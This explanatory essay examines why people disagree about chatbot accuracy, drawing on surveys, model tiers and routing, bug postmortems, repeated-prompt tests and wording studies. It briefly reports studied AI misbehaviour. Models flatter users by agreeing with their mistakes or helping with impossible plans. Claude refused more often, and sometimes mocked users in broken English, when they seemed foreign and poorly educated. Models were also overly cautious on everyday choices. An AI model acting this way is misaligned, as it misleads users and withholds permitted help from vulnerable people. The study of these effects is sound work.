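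A scale with few answers can also create a dip in the middle. Suppose opinion follows a single bell curve and people choose from five answers. Suppose also that people call themselves neutral only if they are within 0.2 standard deviations of the average, and that the "somewhat" answers each cover the next full standard deviation. Then about 16% of people choose the middle answer, 31% choose each "somewhat" answer and 12% choose each extreme. The graph of answers has two peaks even though the underlying opinions have one. The developers' answers about complex tasks have a similar shape, tilted towards the negative side, so they could come from a single broad spread of opinion.

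A survey can also hide a split between two groups. Suppose half of all users believe that about 70% of a chatbot's answers are right and the other half believe that about 90% are, with a standard deviation of four points in each group, so that the group averages are five standard deviations apart. If people describe anything from 60% to 95% as "somewhat accurate", about 94% of all users will choose that answer, and the results won't show the split. The large middle group in Pew's health survey could hide a difference of this kind. But the surveys do count against the idea that most users think chatbots are either nearly always right or useless, because those users would have chosen the answers at the ends of the scale.

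### Why online opinion looks more divided

Researchers have found two peaks in product ratings so often that they have looked for causes other than the products. In *Can Online Reviews Reveal a Product's True Quality?* (2006), Nan Hu, Paul Pavlou and Jie Zhang found that 53% of the products they examined on Amazon had ratings with two peaks. In later work, they had everyone in a group rate a music CD whose existing ratings had two peaks, whether or not they wanted to give an opinion, and the group's ratings had only one peak.

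Hu, Pavlou and Zhang attributed the difference to two kinds of self-selection. People mostly buy things they expect to like, which raises the ratings. Buyers who are delighted or angry are also more likely to write a review than those who found the product acceptable, which leaves few moderate ratings.

Verena Schoenmueller, Oded Netzer and Florian Stahl tested this on a much larger scale in *The Polarity of Online Reviews* (2020), using more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. On most platforms, reviews were mainly very positive, with a smaller group at the negative end and few in between. The pattern was stronger on platforms where customers were more selective about what they reviewed. They also confirmed through experiments and surveys that people with extreme opinions were more likely to post.

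The opinions people gave in the Elon survey can be used to show how strong this effect could be for chatbots. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of the people at either end of the satisfaction scale post about their experience, compared with 1% of those in the middle.

| | Very satisfied | Somewhat satisfied | Not too satisfied | Not at all satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 25% | 50% | 11% | 4% |
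| Share who post | 10% | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Share of all posts | 71% | 14% | 3% | 11% |

Someone reading the posts would find many delighted users, fewer angry ones and hardly any who were mildly disappointed. Half of all users are somewhat satisfied, but they write only one post in seven. If angry users were four times as likely to post as delighted ones, they would write about a third of the posts, and the two groups would look much closer in size.

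A blog post about a chatbot takes more work than a star rating, so people with mild opinions may be even less likely to write one. Many people also use chatbots they didn't choose to buy, because the chatbots are free or an employer provides them. The first kind of self-selection is therefore probably weaker, so a larger share of chatbot users than of CD buyers would be disappointed.

### People who give up early

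Satisfied people are also more likely to keep using a chatbot. Elon and Pew both asked only chatbot users about satisfaction and accuracy, so their results leave out anyone who had tried a chatbot and stopped completely.

Many newcomers could stop using even a fairly accurate chatbot because they happen to see an error early. If 10% of its answers are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of five correct answers in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The other 41% of newcomers will get at least one error in their first five answers.

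Suppose all of those people leave at their first error. Someone who leaves after one answer has seen an error rate of 100%, and someone who leaves after five has seen 20%. On average, the people who leave have seen about 50%, five times the true rate. If the others then stay for two hundred answers despite any errors, nearly all of them will see an error rate between about 6% and 14%. People with the same tasks, product and ability to spot mistakes would then form two groups, and everyone would be reporting their experience truthfully.

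Few people quit that quickly. If newcomers leave only after two errors in their first five answers, 8% will leave. The share who leave also depends on what they ask and how well they check. With a 40% error rate, as on the hard tasks in the earlier example, 92% would meet at least one error within five answers. With a 10% error rate and users who notice only half the errors, 23% would notice at least one. Early quitting therefore removes more of the people with difficult tasks and more of the careful checkers, and the users who remain will have a better opinion of the chatbot than the full group who tried it.

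Bad first impressions also last longer than good ones, because people who start with too low an opinion of a chatbot stop using it and learn nothing further. Those who start with too high an opinion keep using it and correct their view as they meet more errors. Jerker Denrell and James March named this the "hot stove effect" in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. They showed that people who learn by repeating what has worked tend to avoid options whose results vary a lot and options that get better with practice.

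Chatbots have both of these features. Companies also keep replacing the models, so someone who stopped using them in early 2025 may still be describing a product that no longer exists.

Many people who don't use chatbots distrust their accuracy. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of American adults said they never used a chatbot. In Pew's full results, 45% of these non-users gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a major reason, although more cited lack of interest (60%) or worries about personal information (54%). Two-thirds of the non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year.

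That means nearly a quarter of all adults avoid chatbots at least partly because they don't trust them to be accurate. Only about 2% of adults use chatbots and don't enjoy them at all. A graph of the whole population's opinions might therefore have a second peak that doesn't appear in surveys of users. But Pew asked whether people "ever use" a chatbot, which doesn't separate those who tried one and stopped from those who never started, so we don't know how many of the sceptics base their distrust on experience.

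Among people who use AI, frequent users are consistently more positive. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 71% of daily users had favourable views, compared with 62% of all respondents. In a smaller survey by Stack Overflow (2026), lack of trust in the results was a barrier to learning with AI for 38% of daily users and 47% of weekly ones. Pew found a much larger gap on health information, 45% against 13%.

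Early quitting or practice could explain this pattern. To distinguish between them, researchers would have to survey new users at the start and keep surveying them, including those who stop using chatbots. Pew is well placed to do this because its panel members have agreed to take surveys regularly.

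## Different products under the same name

Someone who gave up on ChatGPT in 2025 and someone who uses a coding agent every day may disagree because they have used very different systems. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, argued that this difference explained much of the growing gap in how people saw AI.

Karpathy thought many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in 2025 and let it shape their opinion too much. Others had laughed at videos in which ChatGPT's voice mode got simple questions wrong, such as whether to drive or walk to the car wash. At the same time, the best coding agent available to OpenAI's paying customers could work alone for an hour and reorganise a large program. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, the enthusiasts were using the latest models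 inside Codex or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Karpathy also argued that paying for the best model was not enough to see the most impressive progress, because models had improved most in areas such as programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer. During training, a model attempts the same problem many times, and a program checks each attempt, for example by running the model's code against tests. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones that passed. No program can judge as reliably whether a letter of condolence is good or whether someone should change jobs. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy added that the checkable areas are worth more to business customers, so the companies put most of their people to work on them.

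If Karpathy is right, an upgrade will impress some subscribers much more than others. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 40% to 10% on coding tasks, but only from 20% to 15% on requests for advice. For a programmer whose requests are 80% coding and 20% advice, the overall error rate drops from 36% to 11%. For someone whose requests are 10% coding and 90% advice, it drops only from 22% to 14.5%.

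Most people use ChatGPT more like the second person. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI figures in which practical advice made up 28.1% of requests and coding help 4.6%. Some programmers have probably moved to separate coding tools, but they are also a minority of users. In March, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 American adults for the research group Epoch AI. Only 9% of those who had used AI in the past week had ever used an agent that completed tasks by itself.

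### Voice mode, routing and reasoning time

Willison pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, although people could easily assume that "the AI that you can talk to" was OpenAI's best. If a user asked for its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends, it answered April 2024, two years in the past.

A ChatGPT subscriber who typed a question and then asked it aloud could get answers from two generations of model. When GPT-5.1 was the current model for typed questions, voice mode still used GPT-4o for subscribers and the smaller GPT-4o mini for free users, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade*.

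In July 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's voice model with GPT-Live, which passes questions that need a web search or more reasoning to a stronger model (GPT-5.5 at launch). Free users got a mini version of GPT-Live. OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week. That figure includes people who only dictate their messages, but the old voice model could still have shaped many people's opinions of ChatGPT.

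Typed questions could also go to different models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a program called a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the router chose based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the tools it needed and whether the user had asked for more thought. Typing "think hard about this" could therefore send a question to the reasoning model, although similar wording now doesn't change ChatGPT's effort setting. Fortune (2025) listed five variants of GPT-5, including mini versions that took over when people reached their usage limits. The Decoder reported that even Plus subscribers were moved to a smaller model after 100 messages in three hours.

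GPT-5's router broke on launch day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that it had been out of action "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). Willison had called GPT-5 "my new favorite model", while Quartz described a revolt among other users. The fault may explain some of that disagreement, but some of the angriest users missed the personality of GPT-4o, which GPT-5 had replaced, rather than its accuracy.

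Four months later, OpenAI stopped automatically sending free and Go users' harder questions to a reasoning model. They could still select one themselves, but according to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), free users' use of reasoning models had been under 1% before the router raised it to 7%. The router had also reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because users preferred fast answers to better ones.

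When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it described the difference between free and paid access as how much people could use the model. By August 2026, free users had a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send* described as the smallest in its family. OpenAI gave them a "Think" button for harder questions, but The Decoder pointed out that it only let Luna reason for longer and didn't switch to a stronger model.

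Companies usually publish scores for the best version of a chatbot. OpenAI tested GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and noted that this was "the upper bound of what a user might experience". Someone who saw those scores and then asked the free version a quick question could easily conclude that OpenAI had exaggerated, even if the scores were correct.

Many users don't know which version of a chatbot they are using or which subscription they have. In the Ipsos survey, 18% of people who had used AI in the past week said that a service switched them to a less capable or slower version at least once a month, and another 25% weren't sure whether this happened. Among those with access to a paid ChatGPT subscription, 30% didn't know which subscription it was.

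### Free and paid answers compared

Faisal (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, including business accounts, and about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, so about one user in twelve was paying. In February, OpenAI counted more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million business users among more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in fifteen.

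Americans are probably more likely to have a subscription. In the Ipsos survey, 31% of adults had used ChatGPT in the past week, while 4% paid for a subscription and 3% had one through an employer or school. But most of the Americans who used ChatGPT used the free version, so Karpathy was right that most people's opinion of it is based on that version.

In August 2026, OpenAI published a comparison of models, including a free and a paid one, on financial, medical and legal questions that required factual detail. GPT-5.6 Luna, the new free model, gave about 62% fewer responses containing a factual mistake than GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default. GPT-5.6 Sol, the paid model, gave about 68% fewer. OpenAI didn't give the underlying error rates in its announcement, but for every 100 responses with errors from GPT-5.5 Instant, Luna would give about 38 on the same questions and Sol about 32,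 or about a sixth fewer than Luna.

A gap this small would be very hard for a user to notice. If the old model made an error in 20% of its responses, Luna's rate would be 7.6% and Sol's 6.4%. A person would have to check several thousand answers from each to be reasonably sure that Sol was better, whereas about a hundred each from Luna and the old model would probably be enough to show that Luna was better. On this test, when someone had last tried ChatGPT mattered much more than whether they had paid for it.

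GPT-5.5 Instant had been the default for only three months. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that, by OpenAI's count, the model made 52.5% fewer false claims on high-stakes questions than its predecessor. If the two improvements multiplied, someone who stopped using the free version in April would have met about five times as many errors as someone who started in August. This estimate is rough because OpenAI counted claims in one test and whole responses in the other.

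The Decoder described free users as restricted to OpenAI's weakest model. OpenAI objected that Luna, the new free model, was better than anything those users had before. The Decoder accepted this but said the difference in quality between free and paid answers was "hard to miss" in its own tests.

The difference between tiers may also be larger on other tasks. OpenAI said the new Sol made fewer mistakes partly because it made better use of the sources it found. A small model that finds the right web page can copy a tax threshold as accurately as a large one, but no page will contain the answer to a new data analysis. The Decoder mentioned a case in which an earlier Instant model got such an analysis completely wrong, unlike the larger reasoning model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, outside experts compared two of its paid versions on more than 1,000 difficult practical questions. GPT-5 pro,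 which OpenAI reserved for its more expensive plans, made 22% fewer major errors than GPT-5 thinking. If that result is typical, people who pay for the top version will still see most of the major errors.

OpenAI's figures also complicate Karpathy's claim that progress was concentrated in code and mathematics. By August, models were making far fewer errors on medical, legal and financial questions too. These questions have checkable factual answers, so the claim may still hold for writing and personal advice, which the test didn't cover.

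We can't measure the effect of paying by comparing the opinions of free and paying users, because the two groups use chatbots for different things. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), which uses the same Ipsos data, reports that 38% of employed AI users on free plans used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for their own subscription and 76% of those whose employer provided one. Also, people who find the free version useless have little reason to buy the better one, so paying users might be more satisfied than free users even if both groups had the same model.

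### Faults that reach only some users

Two people on the same plan with the same settings can still get different answers if a fault affects only one of them. In August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse, while others noticed nothing wrong. Anthropic investigated and found three bugs, which it described in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

One bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. At first, the bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. That share grew after Anthropic made a routine change on 29 August to how it spread traffic between servers, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

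Some users had far more trouble than these averages suggest because the routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Suppose 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and each user sends 50. If each request were routed independently, about a third of users would have at least one misrouted, but hardly any would have more than two. If all of a user's requests went to the same server, 0.8% of users would have all 50 misrouted and everyone else would have none. The real routing was somewhere in between. A fault that affected a small share of Anthropic's total requests could therefore cause one user repeated trouble while a colleague had none.

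The chance of encountering this bug also depended on how people reached Claude. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% through Amazon's cloud service and was below 0.0004% through Google's.

Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious mistakes into code. The third could make the software leave out the most probable next token, and the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. A user would notice a Thai word in an English reply immediately, but might not recognise a slightly worse answer as a fault. Anthropic didn't detect the decline in its tests, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company didn't publish how much worse the affected answers were, so we can't calculate how many extra errors users saw.

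Something similar happened in spring 2026, when users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change to Claude Code | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers, but users found them less intelligent |
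| Older reasoning deleted from sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting it after every turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| New instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | Scores fell by 3% on one evaluation |

Users could undo the first change, and Anthropic added notices telling them how, but most kept the new default. The second change affected only people who returned to a session after a break. A developer who had set the effort back to high and finished each job in one sitting would have experienced neither. The models hadn't changed, and software that used them through Anthropic's API was unaffected.

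Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the complaints, partly because of two unrelated changes. One was an experiment that ran only inside the company. The other was a change to how the program displayed Claude's reasoning, which hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the same version as the public. While the versions differed, an employee and a customer could have given honest but contradictory accounts of Claude Code.

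Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". But Anthropic gave no figures for the share of requests affected in 2026, and a 3% drop on one evaluation is much too small to turn an excellent tool into a useless one. The bug that made Claude forgetful was probably easier to notice. In both years, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the first complaints from ordinary variation in user reports, so other complaints of decline may have been due to chance or higher expectations. The faults lasted for days or weeks, so they can explain a sudden change of opinion better than a disagreement that continues for years.

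### Opposite opinions within one tier

Most people who used only free versions of LLMs in early 2025 were satisfied with their accuracy, which suggests that free versions aren't the main reason for bad opinions. In the January 2025 survey for Elon University, 69% of LLM users were satisfied with accuracy, and four-fifths of users had only free versions. Even if the other fifth were all satisfied, at least about six in ten free-only users must have been satisfied too, and they were using models much weaker than today's free ones.

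Some people with paid, current models were also very critical. Hamkins had tried paid models before rating their help with mathematics at "basically zero". In the month when Karpathy named Claude Code as one of the products that impressed people most, some of its users were complaining about it. They had a recent model, an expensive kind of tool and, in many cases, the kind of programming work on which Karpathy thought models had improved most. Anthropic's faults explain some of their complaints, but those faults affected different users at different times, and many other errors remained.

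The same person can even get opposite results from the same tier, as Karagila did in January 2026 when asking the free version of ChatGPT about the same proof twice. In December 2025, OpenAI had stopped automatically switching free users to reasoning models, so both answers probably came from the same model.

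## Tests that repeat or reword the same question

When Karagila got opposite verdicts on the same proof, both the wording and the run had changed, so either could have caused the difference. Researchers can separate the two effects by sending a model one prompt many times, then sending reworded versions of it, and grading every answer by the same rule. No users take part, so differences in how people ask questions and check answers can't affect the results.

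A change can alter the answers to individual questions without changing average accuracy. Suppose a new wording turns ten of a model's right answers into wrong ones and ten of its wrong answers into right ones. The average stays the same, but anyone who asks one of those twenty questions will get a different result. Someone who uses the new wording for every question will gain as many right answers as they lose. A change makes a chatbot lastingly less accurate for one group of users only if it lowers the average on the questions that group asks.

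### Identical prompts

Answers vary because the software picks tokens at random and because server load alters the arithmetic. Thinking Machines isolated the effect of server load by sending a Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, which removes the random draw. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City, so answers can differ in wording and still be equally accurate.

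Average scores usually change very little when a model repeats a test. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), several models took a project-management exam five times, and each model's score varied by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) describes 6,075 forecasts that a model made three times each. About 96% of the variation was between different forecasts, and about 4% came from repeating the same one. But a model can be consistently wrong, and its average score can stay steady while its answers to individual questions keep changing.

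### Walk or drive to the car wash?

In February 2026, a question for chatbots spread on social media. The user wants to get their car washed at a place 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be at the car wash, so the answer is to drive, but many chatbots recommended walking. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge*, most reactions came either from sceptics, who saw proof that AI isn't so intelligent, or from AI's defenders, who blamed people for writing an unclear prompt.

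In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) asked each model the same question once and then ten more times. On the first attempt, 11 models answered correctly. Over the ten repeats, five models were right every time, 33 were wrong every time, and 15 were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, including GPT-5, which was right seven times.

The overall success rate hardly changed, from 21% in the first round to 20% in the second, but six of the 11 models that had passed at first proved unreliable. One of them, Perplexity's Sonar, passed the first time with the argument that walking pollutes more than driving because walkers need food, then failed all ten retries with much the same argument. GLM-4.7 failed the first time but passed six of ten retries.

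Wunderlich's counts give an estimate of how often two users would get opposite answers. This would happen about 11% of the time if both asked the same model, chosen at random from the 53, and about 32% of the time if they asked two different models. So on this question, the choice of model mattered much more than chance. People also disagreed on it, with 71.5% of 10,000 respondents choosing to drive.

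Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how close seven models were to changing their answer. They used open-weight models, which researchers can run themselves, so they could read the exact probability of each word. They compared the two answers with the score

s = ln(probability of "walk" ÷ probability of "drive")

A score of zero means the two words are equally likely. For six of the seven models, "walk" was more likely than "drive" in all six phrasings of the question, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8. If "walk" and "drive" were the only possible answers, a model with a score of 2.2 would answer "drive" about once in ten tries, and one with a score of 13.8 about once in a million. Repeating a question therefore matters only when the two answers are fairly close to equally likely.

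Li and colleagues also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The models' preference for walking weakened as the distance grew, just as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Mentioning a car wash made driving more likely at every distance, but six models still favoured walking over short distances and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. This error is systematic, so someone who often asks questions of this kind would keep running into it.

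The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six phrasings, but in Wunderlich's test it recommended walking nine times out of ten. The wording differed, and Li and colleagues made the model answer immediately, while Wunderlich had it give its reasoning. Two users who reported these results without describing their methods would seem to contradict each other.

Text around the question can also change the answer. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question 20 times with each of several prompts. The model was never right when given the question alone or with only a role added. Details about the user's car and location raised its success rate to 30%. An instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result raised it to 85%, and a prompt that combined everything raised it to 100%.

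In the follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same kind of instruction by itself produced 100 correct answers out of 100 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products, it produced none out of 20 with one and six out of 20 with the other. So if two companies build chatbots on the same model, one chatbot could nearly always get this question right and the other nearly always get it wrong. Users can't see the company's instructions, and asking again wouldn't help.

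*The Carwash Test, Part II*, by chorrocks, retested a dozen systems on the car-wash question in May and found that most still failed. This contradicts an IBM researcher's claim that the question no longer worked because the models had "learned" it from Reddit. In July, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 similar traps, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided only 54.8% of them. The models' everyday error rate would be much lower, because Wu and colleagues had kept the questions that made a model fail.

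Li and colleagues also wrote 100 pairs of questions without selecting them for difficulty. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removed the need for a vehicle. When there was a hidden obstacle, the five best of ten models accounted for it at least 96% of the time, although missed obstacles were still fairly common in questions like the car-wash one. More often, the models were too cautious. When there was no obstacle, they chose the more laborious option in 12% to 39% of cases, compared with 10% for human raters. A user who knows the car-wash question might therefore expect a mistake that the better models rarely make and overlook a more common one.

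### An economics exam in five rounds

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models an exam of 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem had one verified answer, and Akimitsu kept the problems private so that models couldn't learn them in training. The models answered every version of every problem five times, in rounds that Akimitsu called waves. The temperature was zero, and no model had access to its earlier answers.

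The models averaged 58.7% accuracy on the unaltered problems. The best model scored 83.4% and the worst 27.4%. Accuracy varied even more between problems, from 98.7% on the easiest to 0.3% on the hardest.

Akimitsu scored consistency by starting at 1 and subtracting 0.2 each time a model's final answer changed over the five waves. The average scores were between 0.86 and 0.88, so an answer changed about 0.6 or 0.7 times, or about once in six repeats. Some of those changes were probably from one wrong answer to another, so correctness would have changed less often.

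To see how the prompt affected accuracy, Akimitsu wrote a second version of each problem that contained a "red herring", a passage that looked relevant but didn't change the answer. These passages had a median length of 37 words. The models answered both versions with and without the instruction "Provide a complete explanation."

| Average accuracy | Without red herring | With red herring |
|---|---|---|
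| No explanation requested | 55.2% | 43.6% |
| Explanation requested | 62.2% | 49.1% |

These effects didn't cancel out across problems. The red herring lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points on average and made 37 of the 38 models less accurate, while asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points. A user who pasted in irrelevant material and asked only for the answer could therefore get worse results in the long run than one who left it out and asked for an explanation. The table shows a difference of almost 19 points between those two habits. It might be smaller outside the exam, because Akimitsu designed the irrelevant passages to look relevant and most everyday questions are easier.

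Models that reason before they answer scored higher, but the red herring lowered their accuracy by nearly as much. They fell from 66.5% to 55.1%, while models with no reasoning mode fell from 44.3% to 30.4%. The exam tested models from 2026, so this weakness hasn't disappeared.

In Akimitsu's statistical analysis, the model and the two changes to the prompt together explain about 10% of the variation in whether an answer was correct. Adding which problem was asked raises this to about 37%. On this exam, the problem therefore explained nearly three times as much of the variation as the model and the wording combined.

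### Long jobs and few tries

Chance can have a larger effect on a long job, because an agent makes many decisions and each one affects the next. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed samples of data and decided whether financial returns were predictable. Two runs on the same sample reached different conclusions 12% of the time with Anthropic's Opus and 15% of the time with OpenAI's Sol.

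Qwen3-32B, a small model from 2025, was much less consistent. Its three runs all agreed on 45% of the samples that contained no pattern and on 15% of those that contained a weak one. When three yes-or-no answers don't all agree, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so any two Qwen runs would disagree about 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. The newer and stronger models' answers varied much less by chance, but about one pair of runs in seven still disagreed.

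In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu reports running GPT models many times on three programming tasks, one of which was to make a piece of code run faster. On that task, the standard deviation between runs of GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting was 7.5% of the original speed. Luu also tried other GPT models, effort settings and prompt styles. The best combination averaged 1.055 times the original speed and the worst 0.986, a gap smaller than that standard deviation.

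If both combinations varied as much as GPT-5.5 did, and their results followed a bell curve, someone who ran each once would see the worse one do better about a quarter of the time. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, they would need about 19 runs of each. At one run a week, that would take almost nine months, and the companies would probably have replaced both models by then.

Luu started these tests to check the claims made for "caveman mode", a prompt that makes a model write in clipped phrases to save money. After two runs of the first task, caveman mode seemed to cut the cost by more than two-thirds, but after 50 runs the saving was about a quarter. The code it produced was slightly faster on average, but it probably made the results worse on the other two tasks.

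When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, some people reported that it was better than GPT-5.4 and others that it was worse. They also disagreed about whether it was cheaper or more expensive. Luu found evidence for all four claims because each was "sometimes true". Luu spent only about 15 seconds writing each test, so the results are a poor guide to which model is best, but they show how a few runs can convince someone of almost anything. Max Bittker, who runs a company that builds training tasks for AI, told Luu that it was easy to be amazed by a new model and then discover that you were still using the old one.

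### Rewording the question

A model's answers can depend on details that don't change a question's meaning, such as formatting, whose effect Melanie Sclar and colleagues documented in 2023. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested politeness by putting 198 PhD-level science questions to GPT-4o, 100 times each with every wording. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

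GPT-4o did about equally well with these two wordings over all 198 questions, but one wording beat the other by 61 percentage points on one question and lost by 63 on another.

Being polite would therefore help with some questions and hurt with others, in no predictable pattern. If politeness raised or lowered the accuracy of each answer by 30 points at random, its average effect over a hundred different questions would typically be about three points. But someone who sends nearly the same request every day, such as a standard prompt for summarising reports, might get the same benefit or harm from its wording every time.

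An instruction about answer format had a steadier effect. When Meincke and colleagues removed it, the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly all 100 times fell by almost nine points, but the share it answered correctly more than half the time hardly changed. The instruction seems to have made GPT-4o more consistent on questions it could already answer.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested more than twenty models on questions that another model had reworded in several ways. For example, "What is the capital of France?" might become "Which city is France's capital?" A typical model answered 37% of the questions on a general-knowledge test correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. The share was 55% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 20% to 24% on tests of mathematics and tool use.

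To compare the effect of rewording with chance variation, Faghih and colleagues had four models answer the same questions in seven wordings, five times each. When the small model Qwen-3 8B answered the same wording of a TruthfulQA question twice, one answer was right and the other wrong 6.6% of the time. With two different wordings, this happened 17.2% of the time. Wording mattered more than repetition in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. Average scores were much more stable, and models ranked in almost the same order whether they were tested on the original wording or all the wordings.

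These results also help to explain how two people could disagree about a model with the same average accuracy for both of them. Let A be the share of wordings in which the model gets a particular question right. If a user tries k wordings, then

chance of at least one right answer = 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ

chance that every answer is right = Aᵏ

If a model has a one in two chance of answering each wording correctly, independently of the others, then a user who tries five wordings has a 97% chance of getting at least one right answer and a 3% chance of getting five. Someone who can recognise a right answer will therefore almost always get one by rewording the question, while someone who needs every answer to be right, perhaps because the answers feed into another program, will almost always be disappointed. Ryu worked in the first way when looking for a proof about Nesterov's method.

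The same difference can affect which model people prefer. Faghih and colleagues compared pairs of models with nearly equal average accuracy. In about half the pairs, the model that was more likely to succeed on at least one of five wordings was less likely to succeed on all five.

Most models in this study were small or medium-sized, so it's unclear how much the best current models still depend on wording. Larger models answered a greater share of school mathematics questions correctly in every wording, and this share rose faster with size than average accuracy did. But when reasoning was turned on in Qwen3 models, the share of general-knowledge questions they got right in every wording fell by 10.9 points, while their average accuracy fell by only 3.0.

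### What the user believes

A prompt can also reveal what answer the user expects. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) cites earlier research in which models repeated users' mistakes, preferred the answer a user had suggested, or wrongly gave up an answer when a user questioned it. Researchers call this sycophancy. Karagila's request to find the mistake in an "incorrect proof" may have led to the same behavior.

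Wu and colleagues found something similar in 2026 models. Their questions took an impossible plan for granted, such as filling up an electric car at a petrol station. GPT-5.5 recognised the problem but helped with the plan anyway in 21.7% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.5%. When Wu and colleagues asked about the obstacle separately, the models often answered correctly.

If a model tends to agree with what users believe, its average accuracy for each user depends on how often that user is right. Suppose that it errs on 10% of questions when the user suggests the right answer and on 40% when the user suggests a wrong one. An expert whose suggestions are right 90% of the time will get wrong answers to 13% of questions. A beginner whose suggestions are right 40% of the time will get wrong answers to 28%. That gap could last as long as the beginner knows less than the expert. But the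 beginner might not notice many of the extra errors, because they would match what the beginner already thought.

### Who seems to be asking

Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether a user's apparent background affects a model's accuracy. They put a short description of an invented user before each multiple-choice question and compared three models' answers with the answers the same models gave without a description.

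In one experiment, the user descriptions were nearly identical except for education and country. The version of Claude Opus available in early 2024 scored 95.6% on science questions without a description. It scored 94.8% for an Iranian user with a high level of education and 69.3% for one with little education. For American users, the scores were 94.1% and 91.7%, respectively. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this experiment, but in another, its accuracy fell by two or three points for less educated users.

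Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals. Across the study's two question sets, Claude declined to answer almost 11% of the time when a description made the user seem foreign and poorly educated, compared with 3.6% when it had no description of the user. Sometimes it replied in mock broken English. A user would notice these failures immediately, unlike a wrong answer to a science question.

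These are changes in average accuracy, and they could affect the same people from one conversation to the next. Poole-Dayan and colleagues worried that ChatGPT's memory could make this more likely. But many of the descriptions were caricatures, and few people describe themselves before asking a science question. The models are also more than two years old, so we can't infer from these results how large the effect is today.

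A user's language can also make a lasting difference to accuracy, but the difference may be smaller with newer models. *KatotohananQA* (2025) compared models' answers to the same TruthfulQA questions in English and Filipino. Average accuracy was 94.7% in English and 83.9% in Filipino. Some models scored up to 27 points lower in Filipino, but GPT-5 did equally well in both languages.

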